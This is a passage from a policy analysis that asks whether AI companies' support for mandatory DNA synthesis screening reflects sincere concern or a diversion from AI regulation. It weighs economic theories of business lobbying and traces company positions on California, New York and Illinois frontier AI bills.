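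A screening bill may also take up time that legislators would otherwise spend on an AI bill. A member of Congress who wants to act on AI and bioweapons can choose between a screening bill that hardly anyone opposes and an AI bill that some of the country's richest companies may fight. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the screening proposal as achievable and uncontroversial, but those qualities would also let it take the harder bill's place. An expert at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that "the battle is being fought on the front of agenda-setting," meaning the contest over which problems and solutions legislators consider at all.

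However, federal action on screening was already increasing before the AI executives signed. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counted three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 in the four years from 2022. The executives joined a campaign that others had built, so they are unlikely to have invented it as a distraction, though they could still have seen that it was useful as one.

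Finally, companies might gain by accepting a modest federal rule in return for Congress overriding stricter state laws. Critics said the draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican of California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat of Massachusetts), would make this trade. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, large developers would have to tell the government about their frontier models, plan against the most severe cybersecurity harms and let auditors check those plans. The bill would also preempt some existing state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gives up state protections "for nothing in return." J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that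 states had led on AI harms and that Congress was "proposing to take those tools away."

Haworth and Branch were not talking about DNA screening, which would be part of such a trade only if someone packaged it with preemption of state AI laws. The June letter contains no such offer, and its signatories even invited states to consider their own screening rules. Of the four possible gains, the trade has the least support in the letter.

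### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists have long studied why businesses sometimes ask for regulation. The best-known account is Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In 1976 Yandle had joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected regulators to need a lesson in economics and businesses to want their costly rules abolished, but he found that many of the regulators understood economics well and that some industry representatives feared he would get rid of the rules.

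Yandle explained this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave legislators a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors one day a week. Regulators liked the laws because they were easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances did best where a real public concern had a "solution" that also moved money from one group to another. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called his theory "crude" but noted that others had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust law and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement.

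Many of the letter's signatories are "Baptists", people who support a regulation because they believe it serves the public, not because they profit from it. They include Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and academics such as Lawrence Lessig and Sayash Kapoor. Ben Brooks, a signatory and an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, remarked on the "unusual bedfellows" in the center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), though he thought the issue important and tractable.

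DNA suppliers that already screen orders have the clearest commercial interest in a screening mandate. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* explains that the price of synthetic DNA has been falling while labor costs rise, which makes it harder for suppliers that screen to compete with those that don't. A mandate would remove that disadvantage at home, although customers might then turn to cheaper foreign suppliers that the law doesn't cover. Mehta and Hopkins say that large suppliers can comply more easily and "thus stand to benefit," and they warn legislators against writing rules that entrench those suppliers. When they discuss regulatory capture, they mean capture by the DNA industry.

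AI companies fit Yandle's story less well. Bootleggers profit directly from a Sunday law because it closes the bars. AI companies don't sell DNA, so they gain little from a screening mandate beyond a safer world and a lower chance of being blamed for an attack. On the diversion view, their main gain comes later, if a separate law on AI developers fails to pass. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to show that screening makes such a law less likely or weaker.

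Yandle's theory is also little help in judging whether a law is good. Whether a Sunday closing law reduces Sunday drinking doesn't depend on what bootleggers earn from it. Likewise, the case for screening stands even if every AI executive who signed did so for selfish reasons. Their motives do matter when legislators decide how far to rely on their advice about AI laws.

### Voluntary restraint that heads off a law

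Research on industries that regulate themselves examines the missing step in this case, which is whether one measure causes another to fail. The suspicion behind that research is old. Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, said of companies' green programs that many were superficial and "some are downright diversionary."

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, worked out when this strategy would succeed. Their model, set out in detail in a 1998 working paper, has three stages:

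- Companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
- Consumers see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, consumers and companies lobby against each other, and the outcome determines how much more companies must cut.
- Companies make and sell their products under whatever rules now apply.

Campaigning is expensive. Consumers have to learn about the problem, find one another, agree on a demand and pay for lobbying. In a simplified notation, let *V* be the voluntary cut, *M* the further cut that a law would require, *U* a consumer's well-being at a given level of pollution and prices, *f* the consumer's share of the cost of organizing, and *m* what the consumer would spend on lobbying. Consumers stay out of politics when

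*U*(*V*) ≥ *U*(*V* + *M*) − *f* − *m*

Suppose a law would bring each consumer a benefit of 10, and campaigning for it would cost each of them 6. If companies do nothing voluntarily, consumers campaign and come out 4 ahead. If companies voluntarily provide half the benefit, the law would add only 5, which is less than the cost of campaigning, so consumers don't campaign. The companies have then avoided the law by doing half of what it would have required.

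Consumers in this example end up with 5 instead of 4 because they avoid the cost of the fight. Maxwell and colleagues conclude more generally that, under certain conditions, self-regulation that prevents a law leaves both sides better off than a political fight would have. But the pollution cuts may still fall well short of what would be best for society. They also found that the strategy depends on how much it costs consumers to organize. Companies have no need to do anything if that cost is very high, and if it is very low, buying consumers off may cost more than companies are willing to pay.

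Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the model on American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which no law limited at the time. Releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. States with a higher estimated share of residents in conservation groups, a rough measure of the threat of regulation, had lower releases. The data support the claim that companies clean up when they fear a law, but do not show how many laws the cleanup prevented.

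*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to learning about companies' voluntary environmental programs. Even fairly modest programs made all three groups less supportive of strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. A letter signed by the heads of several rival AI developers at least resembles that industry-wide participation.

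The June letter differs in one large respect from the model and the experiments, in which companies restrain themselves. The closest equivalents in AI are developers' voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. The letter's signers instead asked Congress to regulate DNA suppliers. If this also weakened the demand for AI laws, AI companies would get the same benefit with less burden on themselves, because the new rules would fall on the suppliers.

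This version of the strategy should also be weaker, because a screening mandate would do nothing about the other harms that frontier AI laws cover, such as cyberattacks. In the example's terms, most of the 10 would still be there to campaign for. The strategy could work only on legislators who care about AI mainly because of bioweapons, or who want to be seen doing something about AI and don't much mind what. Maxwell and colleagues write that policy makers have "a finite amount of time and resources" for an issue, but they use this to explain why each extra dollar of lobbying achieves less, and do not claim that one bill crowds out another.

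### What AI policy experts say about capture

People often use "regulatory capture" to mean that large companies get strict rules that keep competitors out. Wei and colleagues define it more broadly, as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, weak rules or no rules can be the result of capture. A useful screening law would not count as capture, even if AI companies had lobbied for it and gained from it. On the diversion view, the captured outcome is the missing or weakened AI law.

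Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They interviewed one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, and four European and British policy specialists. All the interviewees were anonymous. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

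Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI rules against their competitors. Experts said companies exert influence through agenda-setting (named in 15 interviews), advocacy such as lobbying and private meetings (13), and sway over academic research (10). Some said companies had pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of rules on the general-purpose systems themselves. That position is close to the targeting view's preference for regulating at the point of harm, so some observers may consider it principled while others consider it evasive.

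The interviews are better evidence of how companies might divert regulation than of how often they do. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered most, which may have raised the counts. The sample included no one from a developer to give the companies' side. The interviews took place before the fights over SB 1047 and more than two years before the letter. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying that they have.

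The experts did not assume that every company favoring regulation was insincere. One policy analyst thought some companies could be "very much" in favor of putting public health and safety first. A former congressional staffer suggested a more calculating motive. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its competitors would have to catch up while it avoided further spending. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is much harsher and describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

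### The charge that bioweapon fears help the largest AI companies

AI companies also face the reverse accusation, that they want too much regulation. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, and other critics of AI regulation say that companies use fear of bioweapons to win rules that hurt rivals and open models. They argue that safety tests, reports and audits cost roughly the same whatever a developer's size, so the richest companies can afford them most easily. A duty to prevent misuse could also make open release impractical, because developers of open models can't supervise users or recall a model after releasing it.

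The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the general case by applying Yandle's theory to AI. In its account, established companies are the bootleggers, who gain by "raising their rivals' costs," and safety campaigners are the Baptists. Because legislators know little about a new technology, campaigners can persuade them to focus on its possible harms, and industry lobbyists then shape the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise warns that lawmakers who rush to regulate a perceived technological threat depend on the dominant companies for expertise.

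Critics who think the fear of biological attacks is exaggerated can point to a study, cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, in which biological agents accounted for 0.02 percent of terrorist attacks. But past attacks are weak evidence about a danger that new technology may increase, and the worst biological attack could do far more damage than the rarity of such attacks suggests.

There is little evidence that AI companies seek such barriers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. It adds that large firms have often used existing regulation to their advantage. An economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, since that cost already keeps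 most competitors out. Another expert said in early 2024 that AI developers had no commercial success to protect yet. That second reason is weaker now, because generative AI had reached 53 percent of the world's population by 2026, according to a Stanford study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

The people making this charge also have interests at stake. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate accusations of regulatory capture are sincere. Their examples include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI start-ups, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released open models. Andreessen's and LeCun's interests don't make them wrong, just as an AI company's interest in avoiding regulation doesn't make it wrong about DNA screening.

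The two accusations imply opposite kinds of lobbying. A company trying to shut out competitors should favor strict duties on all AI developers, oppose exemptions for small ones and support limits on open models. A company trying to divert regulation should oppose or weaken duties on AI developers, seek exemptions for itself and direct lawmakers to other industries. One company could do both at different times or on different bills, but the same lobbying cannot be evidence for both accusations.

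The June letter does not fit well with the charge that AI companies are trying to shut out competitors. A screening mandate would place no burden on a company's AI rivals. It would also stop some attacks planned with open models, which weakens the argument for restricting those models. At most, the signatories helped publicize a danger that someone could later cite to justify such restrictions.

Companies' positions on some state laws fit neither accusation well. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires leading AI developers to publish safety frameworks and have outside auditors check their compliance each year. Three technology trade groups opposed it. A company trying to avoid all regulation would not have endorsed the bill, and endorsing it would do little to burden small rivals,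 because it is aimed at leading developers. The former staffer's explanation may fit better, because the auditors only check each company against its own promises. New York's RAISE Act supports the diversion view more clearly, because legislators dropped a similar audit requirement after months of negotiation that, the center says, industry heavily influenced.

### Sincere support and strategic support

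Even a company's open support for a law is hard to interpret. Some historians found that American businesses had endorsed new social programs shortly before Congress passed them, and concluded that businesses wanted the programs. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, objected that a company that expects to lose may endorse the least bad option still available. They call the difficulty of telling such an endorsement apart from a real preference the "problem of preferences."

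Hacker and Pierson use a line of policy options to show that the winner of a vote may not have had the most influence. Actor A likes the options at the left end and actor B those at the right. Suppose Congress considers only two options, both near B's end, and picks the one that A dislikes less. A has won the vote, but B has had far more influence, because both options suited B. To measure influence, a researcher has to ask why Congress considered only those two options.

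One AI company might support a DNA screening law because it believes that screening is the best defense against biological attacks and that AI laws are wasteful. Another might prefer no new laws but support screening because it fears duties on AI developers and hopes that screening will satisfy Congress. When legislators are considering both a screening law and an AI bill, both companies would back the first and oppose the second. Their behavior should differ when no AI bill is in prospect, because only the company that believes in screening would still have a reason to spend time and money on it.

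Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, showed how misleading public support can be in the case of Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans created in 1965. He concluded that the key business groups had opposed the program throughout and that, as its passage became likely, they overstated their support for limited alternatives in the hope of heading off something larger. The visible record suggests instead that business helped to bring Medicare about. Republicans friendly to business voted for it in large numbers, and a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote that industry could "strongly" support one of its main provisions. Broockman based his conclusion on the papers of business groups and members of Congress, minutes of closed committee meetings and recordings of President Johnson's telephone calls.

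He gives other reasons for overstating support, such as gaining a seat at the negotiations. For example, many drug companies backed the Affordable Care Act of 2010 in exchange for concessions, although they apparently would have preferred no such law.

Broockman proposes tracking what a company or lobby group tells different audiences, and how its position changes with the political outlook. A company that supports a rule only in public, or only when threatened with a stricter one, is probably acting strategically. For AI companies, this means comparing their open letters with their lobbying documents and what they say in private meetings. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites a lobbying paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret "high-risk" narrowly for general-purpose systems.

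Other scholars think this suspicion can go too far. Peter Swenson, a political scientist who argues that employers often wanted social programs, replied to Hacker and Pierson that businesses had expressed support in private as well as in public. *Misrepresented Interests*, a later study of Medicare, finds that business was deeply divided over health care and that earlier scholars wrongly dismissed support for moderate reforms as "strategic camouflage." It also finds that those scholars relied too much on the official positions of national business organizations. The same mistake is possible with AI, since a trade group may oppose a bill that individual developers support.

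Broockman's method has limits in a current dispute. He could read private papers and listen to recorded telephone calls decades later, but most of what AI companies tell legislators in private has not been made public. Companies can also change position for innocent reasons, because bills improve through amendment and AI systems have become more capable. The method works best when a company takes opposite positions at about the same time on bills that differ mainly in whom they regulate.

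### What each explanation leads one to expect

Signing the June letter is consistent with both explanations, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart. Four questions matter most, and the answers may differ between companies. The evidence on one of them, whether screening is enough, is more about the policy itself than about anyone's behavior.

| Question | If companies are targeting the harm | If companies are diverting regulation |
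| --- | --- | --- |
| What is their record on broad AI laws? | They object to specific flaws and drop their opposition when legislators fix them. | They keep opposing or weakening binding duties, apart from those that match what they already do. |
| Who pays for the biological rules they support? | They also accept biological rules that bind AI developers. | They support biological rules only when other industries bear the costs. |
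| Is DNA screening enough? | Screening stops most of the danger, and duties on AI developers would add little. | Screening leaves serious gaps that AI developers could help close, but companies resist duties to do so. |
| Does screening displace attention from AI laws? | Legislators pursue both, and companies do not offer screening as a substitute. | AI bills stall or shrink as screening advances, or companies offer screening in exchange for preemption. |

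## Company positions on state frontier AI laws, from SB 1047 to Illinois

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed four broad frontier AI bills, and governors signed three of them. Several AI companies explained their positions on these bills in letters. Readers can use the letters to check whether companies dropped their objections once legislators had fixed the flaws the companies had named.

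### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that reached the governor, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as models made by retraining one of these at a cost of more than $10 million.

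SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm." The first harm it listed was the creation or use of a CBRN weapon that caused mass casualties. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes committed by poorly supervised AI systems, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, as well as other harms of similar gravity.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to

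- protect it against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut it down completely;
- write a safety and security protocol, including tests for critical harm, and publish a redacted copy.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and send a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer.

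An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed starting these audits in 2028, but the final text moved the date up to January 2026, so not every amendment weakened the bill.

The largest fines were for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that put the public in imminent danger. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

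SB 1047 would have required companies that rented out large amounts of computing power to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model, much as a DNA supplier verifies who is ordering a sequence of concern. It would also have reserved one of the nine seats on a new Board of Frontier Models for an expert in CBRN weapons. Whatever their reasons, companies that opposed SB 1047 were opposing a legal duty to test whether AI models could help with biological weapons.

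### The opposition from Meta, Google and OpenAI

Meta and Google objected to SB 1047 in June 2024, while it was still before Assembly committees. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter to Wiener from Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president. Sherman wrote that Meta shared the goal of developing the most capable models safely, but objected that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers."

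The second complaint mattered especially to Meta, which released models for others to download and modify. The bill's final text limited the shutdown duty to models and copies under the developer's own control. But it did still require developers to assess whether other people's modifications could make their models dangerous, which is hard to do when anyone can alter the model.

Google's letter came from Alice Friend, its head of AI and emerging technology policy. She told Assembly members and the governor's administration that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks (Korte and Gardiner, 2024, *Big Tech and the little guy*).

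Wiener amended the bill substantially in August. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that he had dropped a proposed regulatory body and replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one. The June letters from Meta and Google are therefore evidence of their views on an earlier, stricter bill.

OpenAI came out against the bill on August 21, after those amendments and a week before the Assembly vote. In a letter to Wiener signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, the company supported the aim of developing frontier models safely. Apart from arguing that CBRN risks belong with the federal government, OpenAI mainly warned that the bill would hurt competitiveness by slowing innovation and driving engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It also cited members of the state's congressional delegation who had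 asked for a veto.

Kwon suggested that states write rules on hiring bias and deepfakes and help build data centers and power plants. He also listed three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed. He said one backed the new US AI Safety Institute, one widened researchers' access to computing and one funded AI education. He didn't describe any of them as placing a binding safety duty on developers, and OpenAI's commitments to the White House were voluntary.

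Senator Scott Wiener's office responded the same day with *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), in which he said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" and took this as a sign that OpenAI found its core provisions reasonable. OpenAI's silence doesn't show that, and Kwon had also objected to giving enforcement powers to the Attorney General and a new state board. But Wiener had noticed that no redrafting of the safety duties could have satisfied OpenAI, because it objected to a state imposing them.

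He also rejected the warning that companies would leave California. SB 1047 applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were, so moving away would not have exempted them. He said that the industry had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law and that it had not come true.

Some trade associations went further than OpenAI and played down the danger itself. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms in the bill "theoretical" because nobody had yet misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties. Nobody has used synthetic DNA to cause mass casualties either, but the signatories of the June 2026 letter still wanted to regulate it. An executive who signed that letter could not consistently use NetChoice's argument against AI laws. OpenAI's letter didn't use the argument, and NetChoice's letter is not evidence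 of what any one company believes.

In *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies took the hardest line on amendments. They agreed that efforts to promote AI safety were critical, but told Newsom that "there was no fixing this bill," however often legislators changed it.

Opposition to SB 1047 reached well beyond the big AI companies. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that more than 130 start-up founders and the incubator Y Combinator had objected to its "vague language." Researchers were split, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supporting the bill and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposing it. The state Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. When the bill came back in August, the vote was 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s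 Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### Anthropic's two letters

In the first of its two letters on SB 1047, dated July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill "in its current form." It said it would support the bill if legislators made all the changes it wanted, and might support it if they made only some.

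Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the state could sue a developer for large penalties over a safety plan that fell short of the required standard, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a state agency might well require the wrong things. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting but found full of ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

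Anthropic proposed a different arrangement:

- A developer would have to publish a safety plan, but could decide what to put in it.
- Before any harm, the state would step in mainly if the developer failed to publish or follow its plan or lied about it. It could also act on an imminent, catastrophic danger to the public.
- If a catastrophe did happen and a poor plan had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

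Anthropic contrasted AI with a laptop that a terrorist uses to plan an attack. A court would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which could not have prevented the misuse. But an AI developer, Anthropic wrote, can train its system not to take part in destructive behavior, and therefore has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. Dean Ball and others who would regulate almost everything except the model disagree with Anthropic that developers are a good target for a legal duty.

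Some of Anthropic's other requests would simply have made the law less demanding. It asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, narrower whistleblower protections and no new agency. It also asked to remove the rule that computing providers check their customers, arguing that these checks duplicated federal requirements.

The second letter, on August 21, was from chief executive Dario Amodei to Newsom. Anthropic (2024) considered the amended bill "halfway" between the original and the version it had suggested. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs," though the company was not certain of this, and he did not quite ask Newsom to sign it. The burden on companies like Anthropic seemed manageable to him. He still disliked some provisions, including the state's power to issue binding requirements for auditors, who would have to judge whether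 a developer had taken "reasonable care."

OpenAI and Anthropic sent their letters on the same day, and both thought that national security risks might in principle belong with the federal government. Kwon concluded that California should leave those risks to the federal government. Amodei was willing to accept a state law because he expected that serious misuse might be only one to three years away and doubted that Congress would act in time. He suggested that California could draw on federal expertise by using guidance from the AI Safety Institute.

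Anthropic's conduct roughly fits the targeting view. It named flaws in the bill, legislators fixed about half of them, and it became more favorable. A skeptic can correctly answer that the changes also removed some of the provisions that would have constrained Anthropic most, and that the remaining duties resembled a policy it already had. But Anthropic did not look for a new reason to oppose the bill after getting some of what it wanted.

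### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

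Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as the companies wanted, but he rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill. He wrote that he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe to act. His worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public was closer to what Google had said in June.

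AI companies' opposition surely made it easier for Newsom to veto the bill, but he had also heard from start-ups, academics and members of Congress, so the veto can't be attributed to the companies alone.

### SB 53 and the retreat from audits

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to suggest a framework. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on the group's June 2025 report, and Newsom signed it that September.

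The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on September 11, describes the requirements of Wiener's second attempt. The bill keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers," those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model they release, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The first qualifying incident listed is a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon.

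The staff cited a classroom exercise at MIT to explain the concern about biology. Within an hour, students using chatbots had identified four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The chatbots also explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and how to find suppliers that might not screen orders. The exercise doesn't show that the students could have made a virus, but it does explain why a legislator might want to impose duties on both AI developers and DNA suppliers. The researchers recommended outside evaluation of AI models and strict screening of DNA orders.

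SB 53 became weaker on its way through the legislature. The committee staff wrote that recent amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns." Legislators

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
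- narrowed the incidents that developers had to report.

Because of the last change, the theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident under the amended SB 53 only if it leads to death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the official list of SB 53's supporters and opponents. It said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many others already followed. It argued that without a law, companies might feel pressure to cut back their safety work and disclosures to compete. SB 53 was easy for Anthropic to support because it was closer than SB 1047 to what the company had asked for in July 2024.

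| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as amended in September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers decide what is in their safety plans | Partly; plans had to meet a duty of reasonable care | Yes |
| No new regulator | Partly; the planned division went, but a new board remained | Yes |
| 15 days to report incidents | No; 72 hours | Yes, but 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
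| No customer checks by computing providers | No | Yes |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | No | Yes |
| Shared liability if a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | Yes, the quality of the plan would count | No |

SB 53 leaves out the request that would have burdened developers most, which was for stronger incentives such as greater liability. Amodei had warned in August 2024 that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Under SB 53, California can penalize a company for breaking its own promises, but the law sets no standard for those promises. Anthropic conceded that the bill wasn't perfect and supported it anyway. That may have been a sensible compromise after the SB 1047 veto, or Anthropic may have been comfortable with the bill because it required what the company already did.

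OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear on the committee's list. They were not necessarily neutral, because a company can write to the governor, speak privately to legislators or leave the matter to a trade association. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. If that is right, the first three had less reason to fight it than SB 1047.

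The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and several other trade associations registered opposition to SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further. These three asked for developers to have at least 60 days to correct violations before facing penalties, and for a guarantee that developers would not be responsible for models that others had substantially modified. They also considered a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

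The associations' first complaint was that SB 53 covered large developers and left out small ones, whose models could be just as dangerous. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, and could cite both Newsom's veto message and his expert group in support. The complaint has merit, but acting on it would have extended the bill's costs to smaller companies. Critics of SB 1047, including the associations, had objected that it would do the same and threaten start-ups.

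The analysis also doesn't show who got the audits removed, because the staff attributed the narrowing to the opposition as a whole, not to a named developer. Anthropic supported the version without audits, but that doesn't show it asked for their removal. In 2024 it had listed outside auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still under discussion in California. Both bills required developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but New York's was stricter in several ways. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, extended whistleblower protections to contractors as well as employees, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later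 ones. Unlike SB 53, it did not require a separate transparency report for each model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the earlier figures. It keeps the 72-hour deadline.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights linked the removal of the RAISE Act's outside audit requirement to industry influence, but it is unclear when the requirement was removed. The California staff's comparison, written three months after the New York vote, lists no audit among the act's main duties, so legislators may have dropped the requirement before they passed the bill rather than during the later talks with Hochul.

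It is even harder to tell which company asked for what, because "industry" could mean a frontier developer, a trade association, an investor or all of them. Opponents later funded a campaign against the act's sponsor, but this doesn't show what any one developer wanted in the negotiations. The RAISE Act is good evidence that industry pressure weakens AI laws, but it shows little about OpenAI, Google or Anthropic individually.

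### Illinois and the return of outside audits

Illinois then enacted the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, requires annual audits. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, while TechNet and other trade groups opposed it.

This was not new for Anthropic. It had worried that SB 1047's auditors would need to decide what counted as "reasonable care." Illinois auditors only check whether a company follows its own published framework, which largely avoids that problem but also makes the audit easier to pass.

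OpenAI's position changed much more. In 2024 it told Wiener that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. That objection to SB 1047 also applies to Illinois's SB 315, which is a state law covering frontier models, and Congress had still not passed a comparable law. Better drafting therefore cannot fully explain OpenAI's change in position.

OpenAI may have had other reasons to endorse SB 315. By 2026 California and New York both had laws, and complying with similar duties in a third state adds less work than complying with the first state's law. Unlike SB 1047, the Illinois law doesn't forbid a developer to release a dangerous model. OpenAI may also have come to think that the danger was closer, or concluded that some state regulation was inevitable and that SB 315 was the least bad version available. This last possibility is Hacker and Pierson's "problem of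 preferences," and a public endorsement cannot rule it out. Even so, OpenAI endorsed an annual outside check on itself that two other states had decided not to require, which is hard to describe as diverting regulation elsewhere.

In September 2026, California was again considering outside checks on AI, in two more bills. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private organizations certify AI developers and given certified companies some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors. Because companies want legal protection, support for SB 813 would be weak evidence that a company is willing to accept regulation. The register would mostly regulate auditors, but it could make audits like those in Illinois more credible.

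### The positions side by side

The table shows what each company did publicly on three of the bills. It leaves out the RAISE Act because the changes to that law cannot be traced to particular companies, and SB 813 and AB 1405 because the developers' positions on them are unclear.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (California, signed September 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, signed July 2026) |
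| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Opposed, August 21, 2024 | Not registered, September 2025 | Supported, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, July 23, 2024; thought benefits likely outweighed costs, August 21 | Supported, September 2025 | Supported, 2026 |
| Google | Opposed, June 2024 | Not registered, September 2025 | Unclear |
| Meta | Opposed, June 2024 | Not registered, September 2025 | Unclear |
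| *Trade associations* | NetChoice and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed, August and September 2024 | Chamber of Progress and others opposed; TechNet and others sought changes, September 2025 | TechNet and two others opposed, 2026 |

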